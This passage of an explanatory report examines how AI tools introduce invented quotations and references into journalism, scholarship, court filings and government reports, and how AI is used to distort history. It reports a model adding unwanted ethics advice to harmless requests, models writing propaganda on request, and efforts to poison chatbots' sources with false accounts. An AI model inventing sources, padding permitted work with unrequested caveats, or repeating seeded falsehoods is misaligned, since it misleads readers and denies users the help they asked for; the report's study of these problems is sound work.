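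The EBU and BBC do not seem to have repeated their study in 2026. When the EBU called for rules on AI and news in July, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still reported the figures from the previous October. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since begun a series of tests. For its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact's staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, but the chatbots were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

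These studies mostly cover quick answers, whereas research agents run many searches and follow up what they find before they write. GPT-6.2 Astra worked this way when it identified the maker of the anonymous sketchbook, but one success can't provide an error rate. Rao and Callison-Burch's paper has "agents" in its title, but each model received one prompt and gave one reply, so its results can't provide an error rate for research agents either.

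### Invented quotations in journalism and books

In the EBU and BBC study, 1,053 answers contained direct quotations. Of these, 12% had significant errors in the quotations, with Gemini the highest at 20% and Copilot the lowest at 4%. The answers with these errors made up just under 5% of all answers in the study.

One case suggests how a model can build a false quotation out of accurate reports. ChatGPT quoted the former Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". Trudeau had said "It's a very stupid thing to do", and several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war. ChatGPT probably turned the outlets' paraphrase into a direct quotation.

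Such quotations have also appeared in news stories. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found that the technology site WinBuzzer had published an invented quotation from Corynne McSherry, a member of the foundation's staff, with a link to an article that did not exist. The journalist, who was also the site's founder and editor-in-chief, used the quotation again in two later stories. He admitted that the quotations were bogus and blamed the AI tools he used for research and citations.

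Another publication, the *Arabian Post*, quoted a supposed EFF expert named Linh Nguyen, whom nobody at EFF had heard of. In June 2026, EFF listed five more invented staff members, all quoted on one news site within two months. An invented speaker should be easier to expose than an invented remark by a real person, because the supposed employer can check its records.

Experienced journalists have made the same mistake. Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, published made-up quotations from eight people in a post about an issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The freelance journalist Menno van den Bos found AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of the 53 posts in Vandermeersch's newsletter. Vandermeersch's employer, the publisher Mediahuis, suspended him. He said he had used AI tools to summarise reports and had trusted the summaries.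 A summary is a paraphrase, so putting quotation marks around its wording creates a false quotation even if the summary is accurate.

One of the eight wrote the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s article about the affair, after spending many minutes searching for an occasion on which they might have made the supposed remark. If a speaker needs that long to check their own words, a reader has little chance of settling the matter alone, and no way to ask a speaker who died in 1950.

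Books can also contain invented or misattributed quotations. Knibbs reports in *Book About AI and Truth Contains AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes, Author Admits* that Steve Rosenbaum acknowledged "improperly attributed or synthetic" quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI distorts people's sense of reality. The *Columbia Journalism Review* also reported that a new book by the British commentator Matt Goodwin appeared to contain quotations that did not exist, and that a few of its citations had "ChatGPT" in the web address. Such an address suggests that the link came from a chatbot, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot invented the quotations. To establish which quotations are false, someone would have to compare them with the original speeches and texts.

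## How many invented sources have entered the published record?

Two estimates put the number of invented references above 100,000 for 2025 alone. One finds about 147,000 in four large collections of papers, and the other suggests that more than 110,000 publications contain at least one. An audit of medical papers that checked references individually found only 4,046 in just over three years, probably because it left out the references most likely to be false. There seems to be no comparable count for historians' footnotes, although archivists already receive requests for documents that never existed.

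### Counting the excess

Tests of chatbots measure how often models invent references, but not how many of those references authors catch before publishing. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for invented references among 111 million references from 2.5 million papers published from 2020 onwards. A program searched two scholarly databases for each title and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed newspaper articles and other non-academic items from the remainder, and the researchers corrected titles that the software had misread. That left 1.54% without a match, which they looked up in Google Scholar.

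A cited title with no database match may still be real, because databases miss small journals and software garbles some titles. The rate of unmatched titles stayed about the same from 2020 until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treat that rate as ordinary error and count only the excess.

Suppose that in one month of 2022 a repository's papers contained 100,000 references, and 800 of them, or 0.8%, had no match. In a month of 2025 its papers contain 200,000 references, and 2,380 have no match. Ordinary error should account for 0.8% of the 200,000, or 1,600. The excess is the other 780, or 0.39% of all the references. The method estimates how many references are invented, but it can't identify which of the 2,380 they are.

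Zhao and colleagues estimated the excess for August 2025 as follows:

| Repository | Main subjects | Share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Mathematics, physics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four repositories gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. SSRN, the only one that covers the humanities, has by far the highest rate.

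The estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed as common as they were in 2022. Some of the excess could be harmless if, for example, authors now cite more very recent work that the databases have not yet indexed. But the excess tends to be larger in arXiv subfields where language models are estimated to have contributed more to the writing. The correlation is 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match.

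The estimate could also be too low. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers cited it, so an invented article that many authors have cited would be counted as real. They looked only for titles that don't exist, so they missed real works cited for claims they don't contain.

Most affected papers contain a few invented references among many real ones. This suggests that the rise comes from many authors accepting a chatbot's suggestions without checking them all, not from a few people producing entirely fake papers. On arXiv, these papers' senior authors had published 62% less before 2023 than those of comparable papers. Real scholars named in the invented references have on average 69% more publications than the people named in genuine references from the same month and field. Anyone who later used citation counts to write a discipline's history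 would slightly overestimate how dominant its best-known members were.

### Why two audits of medical papers disagree

In May 2026 Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published another audit in *The Lancet*. It covered about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, the free archive of biomedical articles that Zhao and colleagues had sampled. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz's group found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers published in roughly the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

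Most of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, but a 2025 paper on urinary surgery had 18 among the 30 that the program checked. Those 18 attributed work on the paper's narrow subject to real urologists.

Zhao and colleagues found about twenty times as many fabricated references as Topaz and colleagues when both results are expressed per 10,000 references. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million papers, or about 39 per paper, so 10,000 papers contain roughly 393,000 checked references, and the rate is about 1.3 per 10,000 references. Zhao and colleagues' figure for the same archive is 0.27%, or 27 per 10,000, even though it is for August, when the problem was probably a little less common.

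The choice of references is probably the main cause. According to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026), Topaz and colleagues checked only references that had a PubMed number and excluded the other 23%. An article that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so their program could catch a reference to one only if it gave another article's number.

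This could account for the whole gap. About 7,700 of every 10,000 references had a PubMed number, and at Topaz's rate one of those was invented. For the total to reach 27, 26 of the 2,300 unchecked references would also have to be invented. That rate of 1.1% is plausible, since invented works are most likely to end up in this group, and it is lower than the rate on SSRN.

Topaz's program also applied several filters to avoid wrongly accusing authors. About 91% of the references it labelled as fabricated were fabricated, but Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the group did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

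On the other hand, Zhao and colleagues may count some real works as invented. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a dental journal citing an article of his that he did not recognise. The citation was a garbled reference to a preprint he had posted in 2021, with *Nature* given as the journal. A program that matches titles will miss a real work if a chatbot has changed its title enough.

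Naddaf and Quill's own investigation for *Nature* provides a third estimate. With the company Grounded AI, they screened more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found 65 with at least one reference they could not trace. If that rate of about 1.6% holds for the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 contain untraceable references. The true figure may be higher, because they did not check a few hundred other suspicious publications by hand. But they also did not subtract the rate at which authors made such errors before chatbots existed.

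This is closer to Zhao and colleagues' result than to Topaz's one paper in 458 (0.2%). Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with an invented reference rose by at least 2 percentage points in every repository. Topaz's audit is therefore better evidence of the trend than of the total, but it has the advantage of identifying particular references, which readers can look up and editors can correct.

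### Computing conferences

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from three leading conferences in computational linguistics, the field that studies language models. Software flagged 2,950 papers with suspicious references. The researchers checked these by hand and found invented references in 295, of which 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The share of affected papers rose from about 0.3% to 2.6% in a year.

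Only one in ten of the suspicious papers had an invented reference, so an automatic count would have greatly exaggerated the problem. The count of 295 is still a minimum, because the software considered only references that mentioned the field's own conferences or arXiv.

Other computing conferences show a similar rise. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably invented. It counted a reference only if the work did not exist or the list of authors was substantially wrong. Some of the affected papers had won awards. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, confirmed three invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in its 2026 proceedings. One gave the title of a real paper but credited it to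 well-known scholars, none of whom had written it.

Invented references existed before chatbots. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes one that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar. Authors have long copied references from one another without opening the works, and an invented reference spreads this way whether a person or a chatbot made it up.

### Requests for documents that do not exist

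Zhao and colleagues' method would not work for a footnote that cites an archive, a box and a folder, because no database lists the world's archival documents. The evidence on invented footnotes of this kind comes from the staff who answer readers' questions.

Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that chatbots have sent people looking for a *Journal of International Relief* and an "International Humanitarian Digital Repository", neither of which exists. The ICRC's notice about invented archival references also lists other reasons why a cited document may not be found, such as an incomplete citation or a document that another institution holds. Its staff therefore can't assume that a chatbot is behind every request for a document they can't find.

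The Library of Virginia, which holds the state's archives, estimates that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of these cite publications or unique documents that do not exist, so the share of questions with a false reference must be smaller. Sarah Falls, who oversees the library's work with researchers, told Vergano that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

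A published book leaves traces in library catalogues, reviews and other books' notes. Searching these takes minutes, and if none of them mentions the book, it almost certainly does not exist. A letter, however, may survive in a single copy that no catalogue describes. Suppose a reader asks for a letter that a county clerk sent to the governor on 3 May 1862, and the catalogue lists the governor's correspondence only as "14 boxes, 1860–1864", in no particular order. If the letter is there, an archivist will find it after opening seven or eight boxes on average. If a chatbot invented it, the archivist will open all 14 and still not be certain that it doesn't exist, because an earlier archivist could have filed it under the county or sent it to another institution.

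Archivists also have reason not to dismiss unfamiliar references. A request for the diary that identified the maker of the 1808 sketchbook would have looked as unlikely as many requests for invented sources.

The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to say whether any came from AI. Falls also expects to limit the time staff spend on verification. That limit would protect the staff, but people with real and difficult questions may get less help.

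### Court filings and government reports

Lawyers and governments have published invented sources too. Zhao and colleagues cite, among other cases, an April 2026 statement by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that AI hallucinations had caused errors in a court filing. Courts have an advantage over journals in catching invented sources because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up every precedent.

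Government reports usually have no such opponent. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, covers five cases in which AI-generated text or references embarrassed governments. In Canada, an education plan for Newfoundland and Labrador that called for ethical use of AI had more than 15 false sources. *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources* describes one of them, a 2008 film called "Schoolyard Games" that the National Film Board never made. The same reference reportedly appears in a University of Victoria style guide as a made-up example of how to cite a film. The guide's first page has a warning that many of its citations are invented, but a person or a chatbot copied the example without the warning.

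These reports will later be primary sources. A historian may one day use the education plan to learn what evidence the government considered, and would have to discover that some of the sources it cites never existed.

### Do false references feed on themselves?

Xu et al. and Zhao et al. both fear a feedback loop in which an invented reference appears in a paper, other authors copy it, developers train later models on all of those papers, and those models produce the reference more often.

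Some evidence suggests that copying has begun. Google Scholar creates an entry for a work when papers cite it, even if it can't find the work itself. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of references that match no real publication already have such entries. An author who looks up an invented article may therefore find an entry that seems to confirm it exists. Sakai and colleagues add that an author may take a false entry from Google Scholar or reference-management software, so an invented reference doesn't prove that the author used AI.

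One well-known invented article is "Education governance and datafication", attributed to Ben Williamson, who studies education at the University of Edinburgh and edits a journal. In December 2025 he received a manuscript that cited it. Williamson (2026) explains in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that he had written about those subjects and published in the journal named in the citation, but had never written the article. When he searched for it, he found that others had cited it too.

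A later study by Spennemann traced this reference through 137 papers. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises its conclusion that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Spennemann found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. Authors may have copied these from each other, but where the details differ, models more likely generated the reference again. An invented article can therefore keep reappearing without any feedback loop, because different people's chatbots combine the same likely words.

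False entries can also get into the databases people use to check sources. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, searched Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, for two journals that do not exist. They found 1,655 records of articles supposedly published in them. Most are dated between 2020 and 2023, but the registration system's timestamps show that nearly all were registered in March and April 2026. The most frequent author is Elena Vasquez, a name Claude models often chose when asked to invent an expert. Each record has a genuine DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles, so it would pass a check that only tests whether the DOI works.

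In early 2024, the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team invented a disease, "bixonimania", as an experiment and described it in two blog posts and two reports on a preprint server, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* recounts. Chatbots began to describe the disease as real. Three researchers in India then cited the reports in a paper in the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The chatbots may have learned of the disease in training or found it by searching the web, which is faster because it doesn't require a new model.

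None of these cases shows a model learning an invented reference from published papers and then repeating it. In theory, a model should be more likely to learn an invented reference cited in dozens of papers than one cited in a single paper. To test whether models learn references this way, researchers could turn off web search and check whether models trained after an invented title first appeared in print cite it more often than models trained before.

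### How journals, arXiv and Wikipedia have responded

Until recently, few editors checked whether references existed. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Rejected papers contained invented references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, but the moderators were not systematically checking references, and they probably rejected many of these papers for other faults.

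The researchers also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure excludes preprints that journals never published, including any that editors rejected because of their references. It therefore shows that peer review seldom removes false references from accepted papers, but it doesn't measure how many papers are rejected for having them.

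The penalties are now much harsher. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites a *Nature* report that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from arXiv. ACL (2026), one of the conferences that Sakai and colleagues had audited, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after senior organisers confirmed that the papers contained references that did not exist. The affected authors may resubmit through the normal process. GPTZero, which supplies checking software to EMNLP, another of the audited conferences, announced that EMNLP would check every reference in every 2026 submission. A single unverifiable reference may lead to rejection and a ban on submitting in 2026 and 2027.

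Journal publishers have different policies on fake references. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and does not allow resubmission.

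Wikipedia's volunteers rely on published sources and have no paid editors to check them. Since August 2025, the English-language edition has let administrators delete a page without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that a language model wrote it and nobody reviewed it. One such sign is a reference to a work that does not exist. The rule applies to whole pages, so a single invented footnote in an otherwise sound article will stay until an editor looks it up.

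Some evidence suggests that screening helps. Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that its software flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published work. His company sells the software, however, and screening can't explain the whole difference, because journals also turn down many weak manuscripts for unrelated reasons. Screening should be affordable, since Russinovich and colleagues checked one conference for about four cents a paper, but people still have to review the results because such software also flags many real references.

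The published audits end too early to show whether the new rules work. Medical papers usually appear 100 to 200 days after submission, so most of the papers in Topaz's figures for early 2026 were submitted in 2025. Those papers had 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, up from 51.3 in the previous quarter.

Journals have done little about the false references they have already published. The dental journal corrected its citation of Cabanac in March 2026, two months after he reported it publicly. But Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his group had flagged remained uncorrected.

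## Can AI be used to falsify history on purpose?

Yes, and some kinds of falsification take almost no skill. In one test, five mid-sized models strayed from the facts in 81% to 97% of their answers when asked for a distorted account of an event. People have posted many AI-generated photographs of concentration camps on social media, and some Chinese models avoid discussing the killings in Beijing in 1989. It is much less certain that outsiders can change chatbots' answers by flooding the web with false accounts.

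### Asking for a distorted account

*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called HistoricalMisinfo, which covers 500 events from 45 countries and regions. It pairs a factual summary of each event with a distorted version that a government or movement has promoted. For example, when a tank of nuclear waste exploded near Kyshtym in the Urals in 1957, Soviet officials said nothing or spoke of a small industrial accident. The researchers used a model to turn each event into 11 kinds of request, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post.

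One set of requests was neutral. The other pushed for the distorted version, for instance by asking the model to defend a country against "false accusations". Three language models then compared each answer with the two summaries, and the majority decided whether it was closer to the factual one. The table gives the share of answers that were not:

| Model | Neutral request | Distortion requested |
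|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |

When asked neutrally, the models endorsed the distorted version outright in at most 4.2% of their non-factual answers. More often, they left out or softened the worst facts. Calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" would be an example of such softening.

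Some of the non-factual answers were ordinary errors, not propaganda. One model, asked for a museum label about an unnamed Soviet industrial accident in 1957, invented a burst dam that swept away villages. The rate of non-factual answers was 38% for events in Guinea and 11% for events in Germany, which suggests that the models often lacked information. But a lack of information can't explain the jump to 81% or more, because the same models were writing about the same events.

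Ortu and colleagues wrote the summaries without professional historians, and half of the events come from China, Germany and the Soviet Union or Russia. One judge marked 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers as non-factual, while another, which had also written the requests, marked 28%. Five people checked a sample of 30 answers, and the judges' majority verdict matched theirs 86% of the time. The test left out the leading models. EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), an index from the same research group, includes historical accuracy and covers 17 newer models, but its data are preliminary.

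Not all of the answers that failed the test were bad. One kind of request asks for a paragraph supporting a disputed claim and a paragraph opposing it. The judges were told to pass such an answer only if its conclusion, or the weight of its evidence, favoured the factual account. A model could therefore fail even if it wrote two good paragraphs, which was all the user had asked for.

It can be useful for an AI to write a one-sided account on request. A teacher might want the official Soviet line on the Kyshtym nuclear accident, written like a 1957 newspaper article, so that pupils can work out what it hides. It also matters whether historians have settled the question. They still disagree about why the Soviet famine of 1932–33 was so deadly, so a one-sided essay on its causes may be fair advocacy, but an essay claiming that nobody starved denies an established fact.

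A one-sided answer does more harm when the user already seems to believe the false version, or when the text is a museum label that visitors will take as neutral. In most of these cases, the model could write the piece and add a line explaining whose version it is and what it omits. A propagandist would delete that line, but propagandists have always been able to write their own material, and a model gives them speed and a choice of languages. The figures of 81% to 97% therefore measure how readily models comply, and only some of that compliance is harmful.

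Newer models differ widely in how readily they help. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the claim, intact or in a more harmful form, in 9% of its answers. The figure was 13% for Claude Opus 5, 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 64% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 91% for Ministral 14B.

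GPT-5.6 Sol always produced a post, but in 35% of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful. In more than 60% of their answers, the three Ministral models added invented details that made the claim more harmful. The claims are mostly about current politics, so the rates for history could be different. But the differences between models suggest that developers have a good deal of control over how a model responds to such requests.

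Caution can also make a model less useful for legitimate requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully carried out only 70% of requests to post about harmless facts, such as France hosting the 2024 Olympics, partly because it added unwanted advice about journalistic ethics. A history teacher with an ordinary request could run into the same problem.

Holocaust denial seems to be one of the subjects on which AI models have better safeguards. *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes tests that the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran between August and October 2025. The models typically refuted denial and other old antisemitic claims better than extremist material in general. They did worst when summarising documents. In one task, JNS reports, researchers asked the models to summarise an article expressing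 Holocaust denial and provide talking points to support it.

Overall scores ranged from 80 out of 100 for Claude to 21 for Grok. The scores measure more than denial, and they depend partly on what the ADL counts as anti-Zionist bias, which is disputed.

### Invented photographs and witnesses

In 2024 UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, warned that people could use AI to fabricate evidence about the Holocaust. The report behind the warning, *AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), describes fake videos of celebrities reading from *Mein Kampf* and an image generator whose filter blocked the word "Holocaust" but not a paraphrase. The witnesses that Google's Bard invented were errors, but anyone can ask a model for false testimony and post it as genuine.

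The warning about images came true on a large scale the following year. In July 2025, DW's *The fake Auschwitz images distorting Holocaust history* (2025) showed pictures on social networks of scenes at Auschwitz that never took place. According to Daily Tribune's *AI slop presents revisionist Holocaust take* (2026), one social media account illustrated the story of "Hank", supposedly a Czech violinist at Auschwitz, whom the camp's museum exposed as an invention.

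The Auschwitz Memorial reported two Facebook accounts to Meta, the site's owner. One had posted made-up victims' names with AI-generated portraits. Meta replied that the content did not break its rules and would stay up, according to Jewish News' *Disgust at fake AI Holocaust victim images on social media*.

On 13 January 2026, German memorial sites, archives and museums published an open letter to social media platforms. The letter, reproduced in Gedenkstätten Hamburg's *Consistent Action Against AI-generated Holocaust Distortions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), describes invented scenes of prisoners reunited with their liberators and of children crying behind barbed wire. The institutions call on the platforms to look for such content without waiting for complaints, label all AI-generated material, and stop paying accounts that spread distortions. CTV News reported that Germany's government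 backed the demand.

The letter gives two motives. "Content farms", businesses that publish whatever attracts clicks, use the emotional force of the Holocaust to earn advertising revenue. Other accounts want to blur the facts or swap the roles of victim and perpetrator. The size of each group is unknown because the people who post are often anonymous. In an essay for Politik & Kultur, a German cultural newspaper, Makhortykh suggests self-expression as another possible motive.

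The owner of a content farm that invents a child prisoner falsifies history by presenting the picture as a record while knowing the child never existed. This is true even though the content farm probably isn't trying to deny the Holocaust and its pictures may increase sympathy for the victims. The genuine visual record is also small enough for fakes to overwhelm it. Prisoners secretly took four known photographs near the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau in 1944. Iris Groschek, a historian who works at memorial sites in Hamburg, said that new AI content about the Holocaust appeared once a minute on some websites, according to CBS News. At that rate, a single website would add more than 1,400 items a day.

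There is very good evidence that these fakes exist, because memorials have saved examples and compared them with their own records, but the evidence of how many there are is poor. Groschek's figure describes some sites at their busiest, and nobody seems to have counted how many people saw the pictures or believed them. The documented cases are also mostly images. An invented letter from a camp guard would be harder to spot than a picture of a violinist with an implausible life story, so the small number of known forged documents is weak evidence that few exist.

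Chatbots can also speak as historical figures. A developer instructs a language model to answer as a particular person, and the model composes what that person might have said. In 2023 an app called Historical Figures offered conversations with leading Nazis. Its simulated Joseph Goebbels denied having intended the persecution of the Jews, although the real Goebbels was one of its chief organisers. Training chatbots to be polite and agreeable probably helps to produce such remorseful answers.

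Users of an app like this know they are talking to software, so the conversation doesn't necessarily deceive them. The risk increases when someone copies an invented remark from the app and posts it as a quotation.

Some museums use a safer design. In the USC Shoah Foundation's *Dimensions in Testimony*, software matches a visitor's question to a video clip that a survivor recorded in advance. The software may choose the wrong clip, but the survivor did say the words in it. Makhortykh thinks more responsive avatars of survivors could be valuable if developers build them responsibly. But an avatar that composes new sentences would attribute to a survivor words they never said, and the survivor may no longer be alive to object.

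### Filling the web with false accounts

Someone who cannot control a model may still try to influence the text it draws on. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a research group, thought the network's intended audience was chatbots. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers.

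Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Only 5% of the answers they collected supported a false claim, and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claims were unverified or disputed. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, and for counting answers that repeated a claim but flagged it as disinformation. Their own study was small, and they call it preliminary.

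They attribute most of the references to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for an obscure claim may find only the sites that promote it. Riddle, a website on Russian affairs, argues that this is compatible with NewsGuard's broader finding, since propaganda is most effective on subjects nobody else has written about. That seems right, since both sides agree that chatbots are weakest on such subjects. They disagree about how often chatbots repeat the claims and whether a plan to influence them is working.

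Later results also depend on whether the model can search. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest in an Estonian test of resistance to Russian propaganda, in which models had no web access. But a NewsGuard audit in May 2026 found Claude relying more heavily on Russian and Iranian propaganda sources, according to Resilience Media (2026). Both results could be true, because a model may reject a false claim it learned about in training and still cite an unreliable website that a search returns.

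There is better evidence that states influence models through the ordinary press. Quelle and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Nature* by Waight and others, which found that state control of the media already shapes models' answers through their training text. Models rated governments more favourably when asked in the national language of a country with tighter media control. Decades of newspaper censorship have this effect even if the governments never intended to influence chatbots.

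Most of this research concerns the war in Ukraine and other current events. Parts of history may be more vulnerable, because many past events are data voids, topics on which little has been published. Thousands of pages describe the liberation of Auschwitz, but a massacre in one village may have only a few, so a single false account could make up most of what a search finds. A lack of competing accounts probably also helped claims about the invented disease "bixonimania" spread.

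China has accused Japan of deliberately using AI to falsify history. In October, the *People's Daily* app published *数据投毒、批量造谣、时间空白……当日本用AI篡改历史* (Wu, 2026), which claims that Japanese right-wingers are feeding distorted history to the world's leading models. According to Wu, models call the Nanjing Massacre the "fall of Nanjing" when asked in Japanese. Wu also claims that clients pay up to 5,000 yen for a 30-second video falsifying history, and that a government AI system called Gennai excludes the war because its data begin in May 1947.

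Wu works at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state institution, and the *People's Daily* is the Communist Party's newspaper. The article names no models, gives no counts and cites no documents. Its description of Gennai is also misleading. Japan's Digital Agency, which runs Gennai, describes it in the presentation *政府内における生成AI「源内」の活用について* (2026) as an internal system for 180,000 civil servants.

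The Digital Agency's *源内で提供されるAIアプリ一覧* (2026) lists the agency's AI tools, including ones for proofreading, help with travel expenses and searching government answers in parliament. The chat tool runs on Claude models and Amazon's Nova, and the Japanese government doesn't choose the text they are trained on. Japan's postwar parliament first met in May 1947, which may be where Wu's date comes from.

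Japanese nationalists have campaigned for decades to soften textbook accounts of the Nanjing Massacre, so the accusation of slanted answers isn't absurd. But it comes from an interested party and hasn't been tested. Testing it would be easy: researchers could ask several models the same questions in Japanese, Chinese and English and publish the answers.

### Grokipedia

A model's owners can shape its account of history more directly, because they choose how to train and instruct it. In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its model Grok, as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. It began with about 885,000 articles and now has more than six million.

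Much of Grokipedia derives from Wikipedia, but its sources differ. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, found dozens of citations to sites such as Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's news sources lean further to the right, especially in articles on history and religion. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that in articles on history and society, government and official sources made up 17% of Grokipedia's citations, compared with 9% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also cited fewer academic works in every field.

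In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie had four language models rate the neutrality of 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 30% of Wikipedia's. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral on average, although Grok's ratings of the two differed least. DeepSeek called 87% of all the articles neutral and Claude only 25%, so the difference between the encyclopedias is more meaningful than either encyclopedia's percentage on its own.

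Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked at what kind of bias this is, using biographies of 1,614 American politicians from Andrew Jackson onwards. A program estimated for each sentence the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. The average difference between the two is the article's "lean". For politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers compared lean with a score based on their votes, where negative numbers are liberal and positive numbers conservative. On average,

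Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A conservative with a score of 0.5 therefore gets a biography about 0.18 further to the right than on Wikipedia, while a liberal with a score of −0.5 gets one about 0.05 further to the left. The two encyclopedias match for people who score about −0.3. Nine in ten biographies of Republicans moved right, but only about half of those of Democrats did.

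Koch and Posztos also checked whether Grokipedia favours Musk's allies. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money. That difference is well within the margin of error.

One explanation is that the model describes each politician as their supporters would. For example, Grokipedia introduces the Ohio governor who signed an abortion ban as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia just reports the signing. But the program can't fully distinguish taking a politician's side from describing their positions at greater length. These studies are good evidence of slanted framing and weaker sources, but they do not show that xAI has falsified facts or ordered a particular version of history.

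The owner's control over the text is easier to document. DiResta and Robertson (2026) found in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that no article seemed to have changed since 24 April, and more than 13,000 suggested edits were awaiting a decision. The public log of edits had also become unreliable. After a mass rewrite in March, nine of ten approved edits to the article on the actress Prunella Scales appeared as rejected, although the text seemed to include them.

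Grokipedia also reaches people who don't visit it, because AI systems cite it in their answers. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 of these citations across ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and other systems, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia.

### What Chinese models leave out

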